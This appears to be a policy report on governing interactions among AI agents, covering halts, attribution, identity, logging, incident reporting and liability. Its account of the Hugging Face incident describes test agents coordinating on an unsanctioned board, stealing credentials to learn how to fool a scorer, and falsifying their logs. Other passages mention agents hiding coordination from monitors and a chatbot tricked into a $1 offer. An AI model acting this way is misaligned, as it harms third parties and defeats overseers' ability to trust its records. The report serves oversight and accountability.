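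Much of the regulation of algorithmic trading would also suit AI purchasing agents. A trading firm remains responsible for software it buys from others, and it must be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market. If it gives clients direct access to an exchange, it must pass their orders through controls that only it can change. A marketplace could apply such controls to orders from the agents it admits, instead of relying on each deployer's limits.

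In February 2026, ESMA (2026) issued a briefing for national supervisors, which also touches on AI, because their practices had diverged on pre-trade controls, governance, testing and outsourcing. According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, trading counts as algorithmic even when people intervene, as long as an algorithm decides any detail of the order other than where to send it. Under a similar rule for AI agents, a manufacturer that used them to place orders couldn't avoid its duties by having a clerk approve each one.

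Those four topics mainly concern controls within a firm, but correlated behaviour is easier to see from the venue where the firms trade. Draft rules in ESMA's *Final Report On Systematic Internaliser notification (new ITS)* (2025) would require trading venues to set up halts, price limits or similar mechanisms, as CMS's *ESMA’s Final Reports on Order Execution Policies* explains.

### Whether halts calm a market

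The Flash Crash allows a rare comparison because the five-second pause applied to futures but not to shares. CME Group showed that futures and shares fell almost in step until the pause, after which futures stopped falling and shares continued to fall. However, this evidence comes from a single event, and CME was defending its own safeguard. According to the futures industry body FIA, the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but far fewer orders were waiting in the market than before.

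A halt works best when buyers are temporarily scarce, because it gives more of them time to arrive. It can't do much about a fall caused by bad news. US exchanges halted all share trading for 15 minutes on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and on one of those days the S&P 500 still closed 12% down. An advisory committee to the two US regulators thought CME's five-second halt had worked in 2010 but might be too short after a major news event, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

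A threshold can also speed up the trading it is meant to slow. If traders expect a halt at 7%, those who want to sell have a reason to do so at 6%, which brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. The best-known example is from January 2016, when China's exchanges introduced a 15-minute halt at a 5% fall and closed the market at 7%. The market hit both thresholds on the first day and again three days later, when it reached 7% within minutes of reopening. The authorities then suspended the rule. Prices might have fallen anyway, so the episode doesn't prove that the rule caused the rush, but the narrow gap between the thresholds left sellers little time once trading resumed.

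Agents could make the magnet effect stronger, since they can watch a threshold constantly and act on it at once. A marketplace could keep its thresholds secret, but agents would learn them after a few halts, and sellers would find it harder to challenge an unfair one. Slowing trading gradually would probably work better. If the marketplace collected orders for pump seals and matched them once an hour, no buyer would gain by ordering a minute before the others.

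### Where the comparison with exchanges fails

An exchange knows its members, applies one rulebook and has a price to measure. Each of these makes a halt easier.

To be effective, a halt has to apply to people or firms that can't return under another name. On an exchange, the member firm is responsible for its orders. On Moltbook, where people had an average of 88 agents each, suspending one agent would have achieved little.

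Without common rules, agents halted in one place can continue elsewhere. If a marketplace pauses orders for pump seals, a purchasing assistant can write to the supplier directly. Even the securities rules needed a regulator's approval and the consent of 17 exchanges, all in one country.

The hardest problem may be the lack of a price to monitor. If a false recall notice leads many agents to drop a supplier, there is no 7% price fall to trigger a halt. An operator would have to use an indirect measure, such as how many agents repeat the same claim within an hour, but a true recall notice would produce the same pattern. Secret cooperation may leave even less to measure. Reid and colleagues warn that agents could hide their coordination from monitors, or that their messages could drift into a form people can't read.

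The precedent therefore best suits a marketplace with registered sellers and standard goods. A group of companies with a shared agreement could build something similar. In an open environment, it is most practical to intervene through companies whose services many agents need, such as payment companies and the developers that host models. A developer could suspend every agent on one of its models, but that would also stop thousands of harmless ones, including some that hospitals or power companies rely on.

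### Delays, cooling-off periods and rollback

A transaction delay holds an order for a set time before it becomes binding. For example, the marketplace could hold every order above €5,000 for ten minutes. This gives people and monitors time to react, and it slows each round of a feedback loop like the one with pump seal prices. The delay hurts buyers with an urgent need, such as a plant shut down by a burst seal. An exception for urgent orders would help them, but agents might then label every order urgent unless the exception cost something.

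A cooling-off period lets a buyer cancel after committing. This protects a manufacturer whose assistant has misread a request, but at the supplier's expense. If cancellation is free, agents can reserve far more than they need while the supplier holds stock for orders that may be cancelled.

Rollback reverses completed actions. After the Flash Crash, the exchanges cancelled trades at least 60% away from earlier prices. Someone who had sold at 59% below the earlier price therefore bore the whole loss, while someone who had sold slightly lower bore none. Uncertainty about which trades will stand can also make firms less willing to trade during a crisis, according to the official report quoted by Benzinga. A marketplace should therefore publish its cancellation rule in advance.

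Many of an agent's actions can't be undone. The manufacturer can restore its parts database to yesterday's version, but it can't take back the maximum price the assistant revealed to the supplier's agent, and the supplier may already have cut a custom seal. Deployers should therefore delay irreversible actions and let the others proceed.

### False alarms and the harm a halt can do

Harmful interactions are rare, so even an accurate monitor will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a marketplace monitors 10,000 products, and agents are pushing up prices in ten of them. If the monitor detects 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it raises nine correct alarms and about 100 false ones. An automatic halt after each alarm would interrupt trading in about eleven unaffected products for each one where agents were pushing up prices.

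A second check with the same accuracy would reduce the false alarms to about one and still catch eight of the real cases. This holds only if the two checks make different mistakes, and monitors that run on similar models may make the same ones.

Halts can do damage even when they are justified. An assistant that stops halfway through a task may have paid for the seals without sending a delivery address. Each agent therefore needs a safe way to stop, which might mean finishing any order it has paid for and starting no new ones. The restart also needs planning, because if a hundred assistants all order as soon as the marketplace reopens, they recreate the surge that caused the halt. An auction like the one CME used would avoid this. A competitor might also cause a halt on purpose, for example by placing a burst of large orders and cancelling them.

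All this favours a gradual response. The operator could first delay new orders, then lower spending limits, and halt trading only if the measurement kept getting worse. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues take a similar approach, in which monitors reduce an agent's authority in steps. They also propose to measure the wrongly restrained agents, delays and lost business that result, and to narrow or reject the design where these harms are too great.

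### Human oversight when agents act faster than people

During the Flash Crash, the E-mini fell 12.75 points in about half a second, too fast for anyone to halt the fall by hand. The last six points took five milliseconds. CME Group pointed out that a blink takes 300 to 400 milliseconds.

Purchasing agents are slower, but they may make too many decisions for people to review. If a clerk needs two minutes to check an order, checking 200 orders a day takes nearly seven hours. At 2,000 orders a day, the manufacturer would need about ten clerks, because a single clerk could keep up only by approving orders without reading them.

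People can still set the limits beforehand, investigate alarms and decide when to restart. The EU trading rules divide the work this way for repeated executions. Software switches the strategy off, and only a designated employee can switch it on again. This is a sensible default for agents, because an unnecessary stop is usually less harmful than an unnecessary restart. It would be wrong for a system such as a hospital's patient alarm, where stopping is dangerous and the safe response is to hand over to staff.

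Those staff need practice, since people who rarely intervene tend to lose the skill. The European Commission's regulation requires trading firms to train the people in charge, give risk staff the authority to challenge traders, and test emergency arrangements every year. The people who monitor trading must also be reachable by authorities and exchanges at all times. Without such a contact, a marketplace that notices a runaway purchasing assistant at night can only block it.

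### Sharing data between platforms

Someone has to combine data from three marketplaces to notice that their orders add up to twice the stock. But sharing live prices and orders among the marketplaces or with sellers could make collusion easier, as sharing price data did in the simulations by Keppo and colleagues.

An independent monitor could receive the data and send back only alarms. It should publish sales totals late, and only for products with several sellers. If only two suppliers sell a product, each can subtract its own sales from the total and learn the other's.

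Monitoring also raises privacy concerns, because a record of what someone's personal agent buys can reveal an illness or a pregnancy. To detect a shortage, the monitor needs only the number of seals ordered per hour. To tell whether one buyer has placed the same order on all three marketplaces, it could use a code in place of the buyer's name, provided every marketplace used the same one. But that code would also let the monitor track the buyer across marketplaces. The monitor could limit this risk by changing the codes every day and deleting the old ones, but it would then miss patterns that develop over weeks.

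Someone must also be responsible for halting interactions. In US securities markets, the exchanges run the price bands jointly and the SEC approves every change. Marketplaces could jointly run similar limits for AI agents, but a private agreement among competitors about when to stop trading could break competition law. A public authority should therefore approve the thresholds and hear complaints from sellers harmed by a halt.

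## Tracing and reporting failures that cross company boundaries

After a harmful interaction stops, someone has to work out which component and which principal caused it, a task called attribution. Within one company, this depends mostly on good records. It is harder when several companies are involved, because each holds only its own part of the record and may have no duty to share it.

### Reconstructing a failed purchase

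Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing manager lets the assistant spend up to €8,000 on pump seals, realises the next day that the limit should have been €6,000, and lowers it. The assistant is already negotiating and closes the deal at €7,000. The supplier cuts the seals to order, so the manufacturer can't return them. (Reid and colleagues describe a similar case with server hardware.)

The investigator first needs to know which agents took part and whom each one acted for. The buyer appears in the supplier's log only as "purchasing-bot", which may not be enough. Several employees might share that account, the assistant might serve several people without recording whose task it is doing, or the manufacturer might never have linked the account to a responsible person.

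The next job is to join the logs.

| Time | Event | Who has a record |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:00 | The manager sets the limit at €8,000 | Manufacturer |
| Monday 10:05 | The orchestrator reads the limit and starts negotiating | Integrator |
| Tuesday 9:00 | The manager lowers the limit to €6,000 | Manufacturer |
| Wednesday 14:02 | The sales agent offers 400 seals for €7,000 | Supplier and integrator |
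| Wednesday 14:03 | The orchestrator accepts | Supplier and integrator |

The supplier's log contains an ordinary sale, and the integrator's contains a purchase within the limit. Only the manufacturer's log contains the lower limit, but it doesn't include the reason the assistant exceeded that limit.

Recorded times can put events in the wrong order when companies' clocks disagree. If each company's clock may be off by two minutes, two clocks can differ by four minutes, so the times alone don't prove that an offer came before its acceptance. If the acceptance includes the offer's ID number, investigators can tell that the offer came first.

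The investigator then traces the authority to spend from the manager to the final order. Here the orchestrator read its limit on Monday and never checked it again. Where agents delegate to other agents, the investigator also checks whether authority grew at any handover. For example, a freight agent that may spend €500 could send the orchestrator a request to place a €5,000 order for it. The orchestrator may place such an order, but the freight agent has no right to request it. Security engineers call this a confused deputy. According to Reid and colleagues, language models are prone to it because they tend to trust the requests they receive.

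Finally, the investigator looks for the decisive step. The failure depended on the manager's first figure, the supplier's offer and the orchestrator's outdated limit, so the investigator also has to ask who failed to act as they should have. The supplier made a normal offer, and the manager corrected the mistake a day before the deal. The decisive step was therefore accepting the offer without rechecking the limit, a fault the integrator can fix in its software.

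### Three ways attribution fails

Reid and colleagues distinguish missing records, complete records in which the decisive step is unclear, and diffuse causation, where no decisive step exists.

If the integrator logged the acceptance but not the limit the orchestrator used, the investigator couldn't tell whether the orchestrator had an old limit or ignored the new one. The two faults need different repairs. Better logging would solve this problem only for future failures.

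A full record may still leave the cause unclear. In the order for "the same as last time", the orchestrator didn't request the size and the reader didn't supply it. The investigator can replay the purchase many times, changing one step at a time. Suppose the assistant buys the wrong size in 60 of 100 replays of the original case, but in only 5 if the reader adds the size and 8 if the orchestrator asks for it. Either change would have prevented most of the failures, so the investigator has found two good repairs but can't attribute the failure to one model alone. Replays also require the same model versions, which a developer may have withdrawn.

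When causation is diffuse, removing any one participant barely changes the outcome. In the pump seal shortage, removing one of the hundred assistants would only reduce the orders from 40,000 to 39,600, still almost twice the stock. Reid and colleagues conclude that such harm can be attributed only to the participants as a group. The investigator can still test the conditions they shared, for example by simulating the morning with the assistants seeing the shortage notice at different times.

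Companies have a reason to claim that a failure had diffuse causes, because that spreads the blame. Missing records can also make an ordinary fault look diffuse. An investigator should therefore conclude that the causes were diffuse only when the record is nearly complete.

### Agent identifiers, credentials and registries

An identifier is useful in an investigation only if it belongs to one running copy of an agent and points to someone responsible for that copy. Two copies of the purchasing assistant can have the same model and instructions but place different orders. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each copy its own ID and a named owner, and not letting it use someone else's login. If the assistant signs in as the purchasing manager, nobody can later tell its orders from the manager's.

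Much of the technology exists. OAuth 2.1 lets a person give a program limited access to an account without handing over a password. SPIFFE gives each running program an identity that other programs can verify, and Microsoft's Entra Agent ID manages the identities of a company's agents. Blycha and colleagues see these tools as maturing quickly, but the tools, like A2A's signed agent cards, don't establish who is legally responsible.

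Verifiable credentials could carry some of the missing information between companies. A credential is a digital statement, signed by its issuer, that anyone can check. The manufacturer could issue one stating that the assistant acts for it and may spend up to €8,000 on parts. The supplier's agent would check the signature before accepting an order.

But that credential would still look valid on Wednesday, after the manager had lowered the limit. Reid and colleagues explain that an issuer can't reliably announce a revocation without a central service in contact with everyone who might check the credential. The usual answer is to let credentials expire quickly. If a credential lasts 24 hours, an agent can use outdated authority for no longer than that, so the one from Monday morning would have expired well before the deal. A one-hour credential would be safer, but the manufacturer would have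 had to issue about 52 of them during this negotiation. For a large order, it may be simpler for the supplier's system to request confirmation from the manufacturer's system just before the deal becomes binding.

The supplier also has to know that the signature is the manufacturer's. Let's Encrypt helped solve a similar problem for websites by issuing free certificates that browsers use to check a site's identity. Reid and colleagues find no equivalent for agents, and no organisation with both the standing and the funding to create one. They suggest that a standards body could create one with government money. The registries proposed by Blycha and colleagues and by the AI AGENT Act don't exist yet either.

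In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, which supports industry standards, open-source protocols, and research on the security and identity of agents. That month, it also asked for comments on a proposed project to apply existing identity standards to agents inside companies. This work could prevent a problem Reid and colleagues describe, in which each large vendor adopts its own identity system and agents from different vendors can't verify each other's identities. But companies are generally free to ignore NIST's standards, and a common credential format doesn't create a trusted issuer.

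### Fake identities and agents nobody registers

A registry that gave an ID to anyone with an email address would be of little use. One person could register fifty agents, as people did on Moltbook, and return under a new name after each complaint. Verifying the identity of the legal person behind each agent makes this harder, although people can still hide behind shell companies.

Other agents will never appear in a registry. Commercial platforms can issue IDs to the agents they host, but Reid and colleagues note that people who run agents on their own computers have no such issuer, and nobody can compel them to adopt an ID. Some unregistered agents work inside companies. Blycha and colleagues believe that most organisations now contain unapproved agents, often without the directors' knowledge. The manufacturer might not learn that an employee uses a private assistant until the supplier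 sends an invoice.

Agents should probably have to identify themselves when they make a commitment. The supplier could let any agent read its catalogue but accept orders only from agents with a valid credential. A general ban on unidentified agents would also affect people with good reasons for privacy, such as someone whose assistant asks pharmacies about a drug for an embarrassing illness. A registry could issue these people pseudonyms and reveal their identities only under a court order.

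Identification also does little against an agent that uses someone else's login, as the agents did in the Hugging Face incident.

### Logs that several companies can trust

The manufacturer and the supplier are unlikely to let each other write in their records. Reid and colleagues therefore propose that each company keep and sign the part of the log that covers its own agents. The companies can make later changes visible by chaining the entries:

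$$h_i = H(e_i,\ h_{i-1})$$

Here $e_i$ is an entry, and $H$ is a function that turns any text into a short fingerprint, $h_i$. Each fingerprint depends on the one before, so a change to Monday's entry alters every fingerprint after it. If the two sides exchange their latest fingerprints with each offer, neither can change its earlier entries without the other finding out.

A signature proves that a company committed itself to a record, but not that the recorded event took place. The chain also can't show that an event went unrecorded. The recording software should therefore run outside the agent's control.

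Full logs contain personal data and trade secrets, such as the highest price the manufacturer would have paid. Each company could store its own log, routinely share only message IDs and fingerprints, and give the relevant part of the log to a neutral investigator after an incident. The companies would have to agree on how long to keep the logs, since a wrong seal may not fail for months.

Reid and colleagues also recommend testing the records before anything goes wrong. A company would pick some finished tasks, ask reviewers to reconstruct them from the records, and measure how long the reviewers take and how often they are right.

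### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented attempt to trace a failure among many agents followed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board through an internal service they could all reach. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They were trying to fool the automated scorer and looked for clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for the safety organisation Redwood Research.

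At first, neither company had enough information to explain the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company reconstructed the attacker's actions from more than 17,000 logged events, but Hugging Face didn't know which model the agents were using. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but hadn't connected them to the attack. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

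Two days later, OpenAI began investigating after an alert about unusual activity in its own systems. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because it knew an attacker had taken them. Its own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. The two companies made the connection nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's systems, using traces the agents happened to leave. An agent ID in the traffic, or a shared list of stolen credentials, might have saved most of that time.

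Some evidence was already gone. *Deviant Machines* (2026) reports that a training agent had left a note for other agents as early as May. After heavy activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the message board. The agents set the board up again four days later.

Wijk and colleagues worked from 1.2 million entries on the board and about 1,300 transcripts. They checked how complete the transcripts were by drawing 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. Names did not reliably identify the agents, because the agents chose their own and two with the same task had picked almost the same name.

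The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, so the investigators had to estimate the times. Most were also missing a small part of the agent's activity. In at least 96 transcripts (about 7%), the agent had falsified part of the record, so that the logged command differed from the one it ran. Signing the logs would not have exposed these entries, because a signature only shows that an entry hasn't changed since it was signed. The falsifications they found were all small, obvious tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones.

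The investigators also depended on OpenAI. It set the period and agreed the questions in advance, and it could remove non-public information from their post, although they state that it removed little of importance. They couldn't run the research model behind about 95% of the agents. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, did most of the reading. These copies made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In six days, the analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI supplied for free. That expense would not be justified for a €7,000 order of pump seals, so deployers need logs that a person can search cheaply.

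The commercial models Hugging Face first tried refused to analyse the attack log because the material looked like an attack. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own computers and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. Other companies should probably choose and test such a model before they need it.

Nobody now disputes whose agents they were, but accounts of their motive differ, and *Deviant Machines* compares three. Hugging Face believed the agents wanted to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues found they mostly wanted to learn about the scorer. OpenAI reports that most already had the right answer but wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. These explanations suggest different fixes, from protecting the answers better to giving clearer instructions about scoring.

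The decisive step is also hard to identify. One agent started the board, and another found the first working credentials. A third acted as a coordinator, and 9 of the 30 agents that the investigators sampled had taken on work that led back to it. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active at the height of the attack quickly joined in. With so many agents pursuing the same goal, removing any one of them might have changed little.

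The conditions OpenAI created probably mattered more: impossible tasks, a service the agents could use to communicate, and a model trained for persistence and teamwork. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) tests this kind of explanation by replaying the first decision, in which an agent that can't finish its task asks for help on a channel nobody assigned to it. The replay reproduced that step, but when the researchers changed what the agents found listed on the service, none of 70 agents posted a message.

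### If the agents had come from several developers

OpenAI was the developer, the deployer and the principal of every agent, so one company held nearly all the evidence about them. Suppose instead that three developers had each supplied a third of the agents, that the agents had exchanged messages at random, and that one developer refused to cooperate. The investigators would have had the transcripts of both sender and reader for only

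$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 \approx 44\%$$

of the exchanges. They would also have had to combine logs with different formats and clocks.

The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A single developer might grant this access to repair its reputation, but if an incident involved three competitors, each would have to open its training data and its models' reasoning to the same outsiders, and any of them could withhold access and blame the others' agents. It would also be harder to trace who authorized an action, because one company's agent might have been carrying out an assignment from another's.

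OpenAI ended the test soon after the alert and reported that the research models had been shut down by 23 July. If the agents had belonged to three developers, stopping them would also have taken longer, because each developer could have stopped only its own.

A milder version of this problem arose the same month, when the UK AI Security Institute had a security incident while testing Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic had the knowledge of the model, while the institute controlled the test environment. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examines the case and refers to a public incident report. Two willing organisations can agree to investigate such an incident together. If the group were larger or more hostile, a public body would need the power to demand records from all of them, as air accident investigators can, though that power would apply only within its own jurisdiction.

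### Who has to report an incident

An investigation can't begin until someone learns of the failure. Reid and colleagues find that public databases mostly contain dramatic incidents that were already in the news, while companies keep less dramatic failures to themselves. Several rules now require reports of failures.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law |
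| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Serious incidents, which under the Code include serious cybersecurity breaches |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Mainly deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks |
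| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | Much the same as in California |
| White House notice, October 2026 | AI companies | No fixed deadline reported | Incidents with their models |

Article 73 is among the high-risk rules that the Omnibus postponed, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

The White House's new Super Intelligence Force issued a notice after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent the police a false tip during a test. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, quotes the notice's warning that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" will not be tolerated. The wording is broad enough to cover an interaction between models, but the notice is not a statute and leaves companies to decide what counts as an incident.

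None of these rules deals specifically with interactions. Article 73 can still cover some of them, because the definition reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page says a serious incident is one that an AI system "directly or indirectly leads" to. If a university's agent wrongly said that some applicants had no degrees and the screening tool unlawfully rejected them, the integrator would probably have to report it. The failed purchase of pump seals isn't reportable under any of the four laws.

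It is harder to say whether the Hugging Face incident had to be reported. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI informed the AI Office, though lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such tests. Under California's law, the attack would not count as an incident involving death or injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents falsified records, but apparently to fool a scorer, so lawyers could argue either way about whether this provision applies.

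OpenAI has also begun to publish its own notices. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* lists among its sources OpenAI's notices on three incidents and nine reports of misaligned behaviour. These are useful, but OpenAI chooses what to include.

### When several companies hold parts of the record

Each of the four laws ties the reporting duty to a company's own model or system. In California, for example, a developer must report incidents that concern "one or more of its frontier models". Nobody has to report on the interaction as a whole, so three companies might send three partial reports to different authorities. They might also send none, because under Article 73 the duty begins when a provider finds a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. When the causes are spread across several systems, each provider could honestly conclude that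 its own system made no difference.

A workable rule would require the first company that notices the harm to file a short report naming the other companies it knows were involved. The authority would give the incident one number, and the other companies would have a few days to add their parts and preserve their logs. Article 73 already covers some of this. It lets a provider send an incomplete first report, and it bars the provider from altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes until it has informed the authorities. If a rule like this had covered OpenAI's internal service, and the company had recognised the outage as an incident, it would have had to save the messages before rebuilding the service in early July.

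Outsiders have few ways to report incidents. Under the AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider and the authorities. A victim such as Hugging Face is neither provider nor deployer, so Article 73 gives it no role. Anyone may complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act, but a victim that doesn't know which model harmed it can hardly say who broke the law. California's law gives outsiders a more direct route by requiring the state's Office of Emergency Services to provide a channel through which the public can report incidents. Such a channel should accept reports from people who know only what happened and when, because an authority with several of these reports may be able to match them.

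### The criticism of the draft EU guidelines

The Commission published draft guidelines on Article 73 and a reporting template in September 2025, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the draft assumes one system, one event and one responsible company. They want it to cover harm from interactions between AI systems and harm that builds up over many events, and to let outsiders and whistleblowers report in confidence. Two of the three work for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which specialises in these risks.

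Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidelines as a draft in August 2026, and the postponement of Article 73 has removed the urgency to finish them. The criticism of the draft is fair, but it applies less to the Act, because the word "indirectly" can cover a system that was only one of several causes.

Their examples, the pricing software at German petrol stations and the Flash Crash of 2010, would not have been reportable even under perfect guidelines, because setting petrol prices and trading shares are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Guidelines can't extend that list, so reports on markets would have to come under competition or financial law. For listed uses, the Commission could still state in the final guidelines that a provider must report when its system was one of several likely causes, even if the provider holds only part of the record.

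## Deciding who is liable when components come from different developers

Even when investigators know how a failure happened, a court may have to decide who pays for the damage. Suppose an employee of the manufacturer asks the purchasing assistant for new seals for an acid pump. The document reader returns the price of the usual seal but leaves out the material, so the orchestrator orders ordinary rubber seals of the right size, which the acid dissolves. The leak injures a neighbour and ruins her house, causing a loss of €1 million.

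She can't sue the assistant, because current law treats an AI system as property, with no rights or duties of its own (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026, *Operational Agency*). She has to sue the reader model's developer, the integrator or the manufacturer, which is the deployer. The court would ask whether each company owed her a duty, whether it breached that duty or supplied a defective product, and whether this caused the leak and such harm was foreseeable. If more than one company is liable, they also have to divide the loss.

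### Duty and responsibility for an agent

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care towards someone to whom you owe a duty of care. A company that pumps acid clearly owes this duty to its neighbours. The developer and the integrator may also owe it to this neighbour, even though they have never heard of her. Mukherjee and Chang cite the American rule that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm must take reasonable care.

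Courts are more reluctant to recognise a duty of care when the only loss is financial, as it is in many accidental interactions. If the assistant's order had used up the supplier's stock, for example, another factory that had to stop production would probably have no negligence claim.

A company can also be liable for what others do on its behalf. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for harm that an employee wrongfully causes at work, even if the employer was careful. This rule doesn't quite fit an AI agent because it assumes that the wrongdoer is a legal person, but a court can reach a similar result by treating the agent's statements as the company's own. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible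 for everything on its website, including what the chatbot wrote.

Some promises by an agent won't bind its principal. Haykel also describes users who tricked a car dealer's chatbot into offering a $70,000 Chevrolet for $1. A court would be unlikely to enforce that offer, because the users knew it wasn't genuine. Davis Wright Tremaine gives a harder example, in which a user asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. Because the hotel couldn't have known what the user had in mind, it seems fairer for the user to pay the hotel and then seek compensation from the agent's provider.

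Mukherjee and Chang explain that under Roman law, a master who gave a slave a fund to trade with was liable for the slave's deals only up to the value of the fund, unless the master had ordered them. An agent's spending limit could limit liability in the same way, provided the other party can check the limit before agreeing to a deal.

Responsibility is harder to establish when agents recruit other agents. Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. The user gave a lawful instruction and didn't supervise the copying, and the developer can argue that its product has many lawful uses. Mukherjee and Chang conclude that everyone might escape liability, and propose that courts examine the agent's goals, its ability to predict consequences and its safeguards as evidence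 about the people who designed and used it.

That evidence would be useful, but the gap may be smaller than they suggest. An employer can't avoid liability by failing to watch its employees, and courts could apply the same reasoning to a company that lets its agent create other agents. The argument is weaker when an agent it recruits belongs to another business. A company that hires a freight firm is not usually liable for the firm's negligence, although it may be liable for choosing the firm carelessly.

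### Breach and defect

In a negligence claim, the neighbour has to prove that a company took less care than a reasonable company would have. Haykel points out that there are no clear standards for developing or deploying agents. The neighbour could argue that a form for ordering acid-pump parts should have a required field for the material. The integrator might reply that its competitors' forms don't have one either.

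Haykel suggests shifting the burden of proof. If a victim shows that an agent departed from published reliability methods or good industry practice, the developer would have to prove that it took reasonable precautions. This would help more with familiar problems, such as missing fields, than with a new kind of interaction, for which nobody has published a method.

Under strict product liability, the victim has to prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. This helps when the harm comes from how components interact, because the victim doesn't have to show which company's engineers should have noticed the problem. The victim still has to identify a defect, though, and both components may have met their own specifications. In the US, strict product liability might not apply at all, since, according to Haykel, courts have usually treated standalone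 software as a service rather than a product.

### Causation and foreseeability

The usual test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. In the acid case, all three companies could have prevented the leak. The reader could have returned the material, the orchestrator could have requested it, or the deployer's staff could have checked the part number on delivery. Each company can therefore be a cause of the whole loss.

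This test doesn't work when many small actions combine to cause a harm. In the pump seal shortage, each of the hundred buyers can truthfully say that the shortage would have happened without its order. Courts have occasionally relaxed the test. In 1980, California's Supreme Court allowed a woman whose mother had taken the drug DES to sue several of its makers for damages in proportion to their market shares, because she couldn't identify the company that had made her mother's pills. If the shortage caused a loss of €1 million, the same approach would make each buyer pay €10,000. But every maker of DES had sold a harmful drug, whereas an order for 400 seals is harmless by itself. Suing a hundred companies for €10,000 each might also cost more than the claims are worth.

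A negligent company is usually liable only for the kind of harm it could have foreseen, although it doesn't have to foresee the exact sequence of events. The deployer could easily foresee that a seal made of the wrong material might leak. The developer might argue that it couldn't foresee this, because its model has many unrelated uses, such as reading restaurant menus and tax forms. The more specific the developer's knowledge of the model's weaknesses and uses, the less convincing this argument becomes.

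California's suit against OpenAI may test how far a developer is expected to foresee what agents do together. The state sued on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. OpenAI ran all the agents itself, so the case won't show how a court would divide responsibility among several developers. But a ruling that the attack was foreseeable would make it harder for other companies to claim that they did not expect agents to cooperate.

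### Dividing the loss

Suppose a court assigns 50% of the responsibility for the acid leak to the developer, which knew its model omitted details but didn't disclose this. It assigns 30% to the integrator for not adding the field and 20% to the deployer for not checking the delivery. The integrator is insolvent and has no insurance.

If each company has to pay only its own share, the neighbour recovers €500,000 from the developer and €200,000 from the deployer. She bears the remaining €300,000 herself.

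Under joint and several liability, she can claim the full €1 million from any of the liable companies. A company that pays more than its share can then seek contribution, meaning partial repayment, from the others. If the developer and the deployer divide the integrator's share in proportion to their own, they pay

$$\text{developer: } \frac{50}{70} \times €1{,}000{,}000 \approx €714{,}000 \qquad \text{deployer: } \frac{20}{70} \times €1{,}000{,}000 \approx €286{,}000$$

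| | Each pays only its share | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | €500,000 | €714,000 |
| Integrator pays | €0 | €0 |
| Deployer pays | €200,000 | €286,000 |
| Neighbour bears | €300,000 | €0 |

The deployer may at first have to pay far more than €286,000. The neighbour will probably sue it alone, because it's next door and she may not know who made the reader's model. The deployer then has to pay €1 million and try to recover €714,000 from a developer that may be in another country. If it can't recover the money, it bears the whole loss even though it was only 20% responsible.

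This can seem unfair to the deployer, but the alternative leaves part of the loss with the neighbour, the only one who did nothing wrong. Unlike the neighbour, the deployer could have protected itself by choosing a solvent integrator or requiring the integrator to have insurance.

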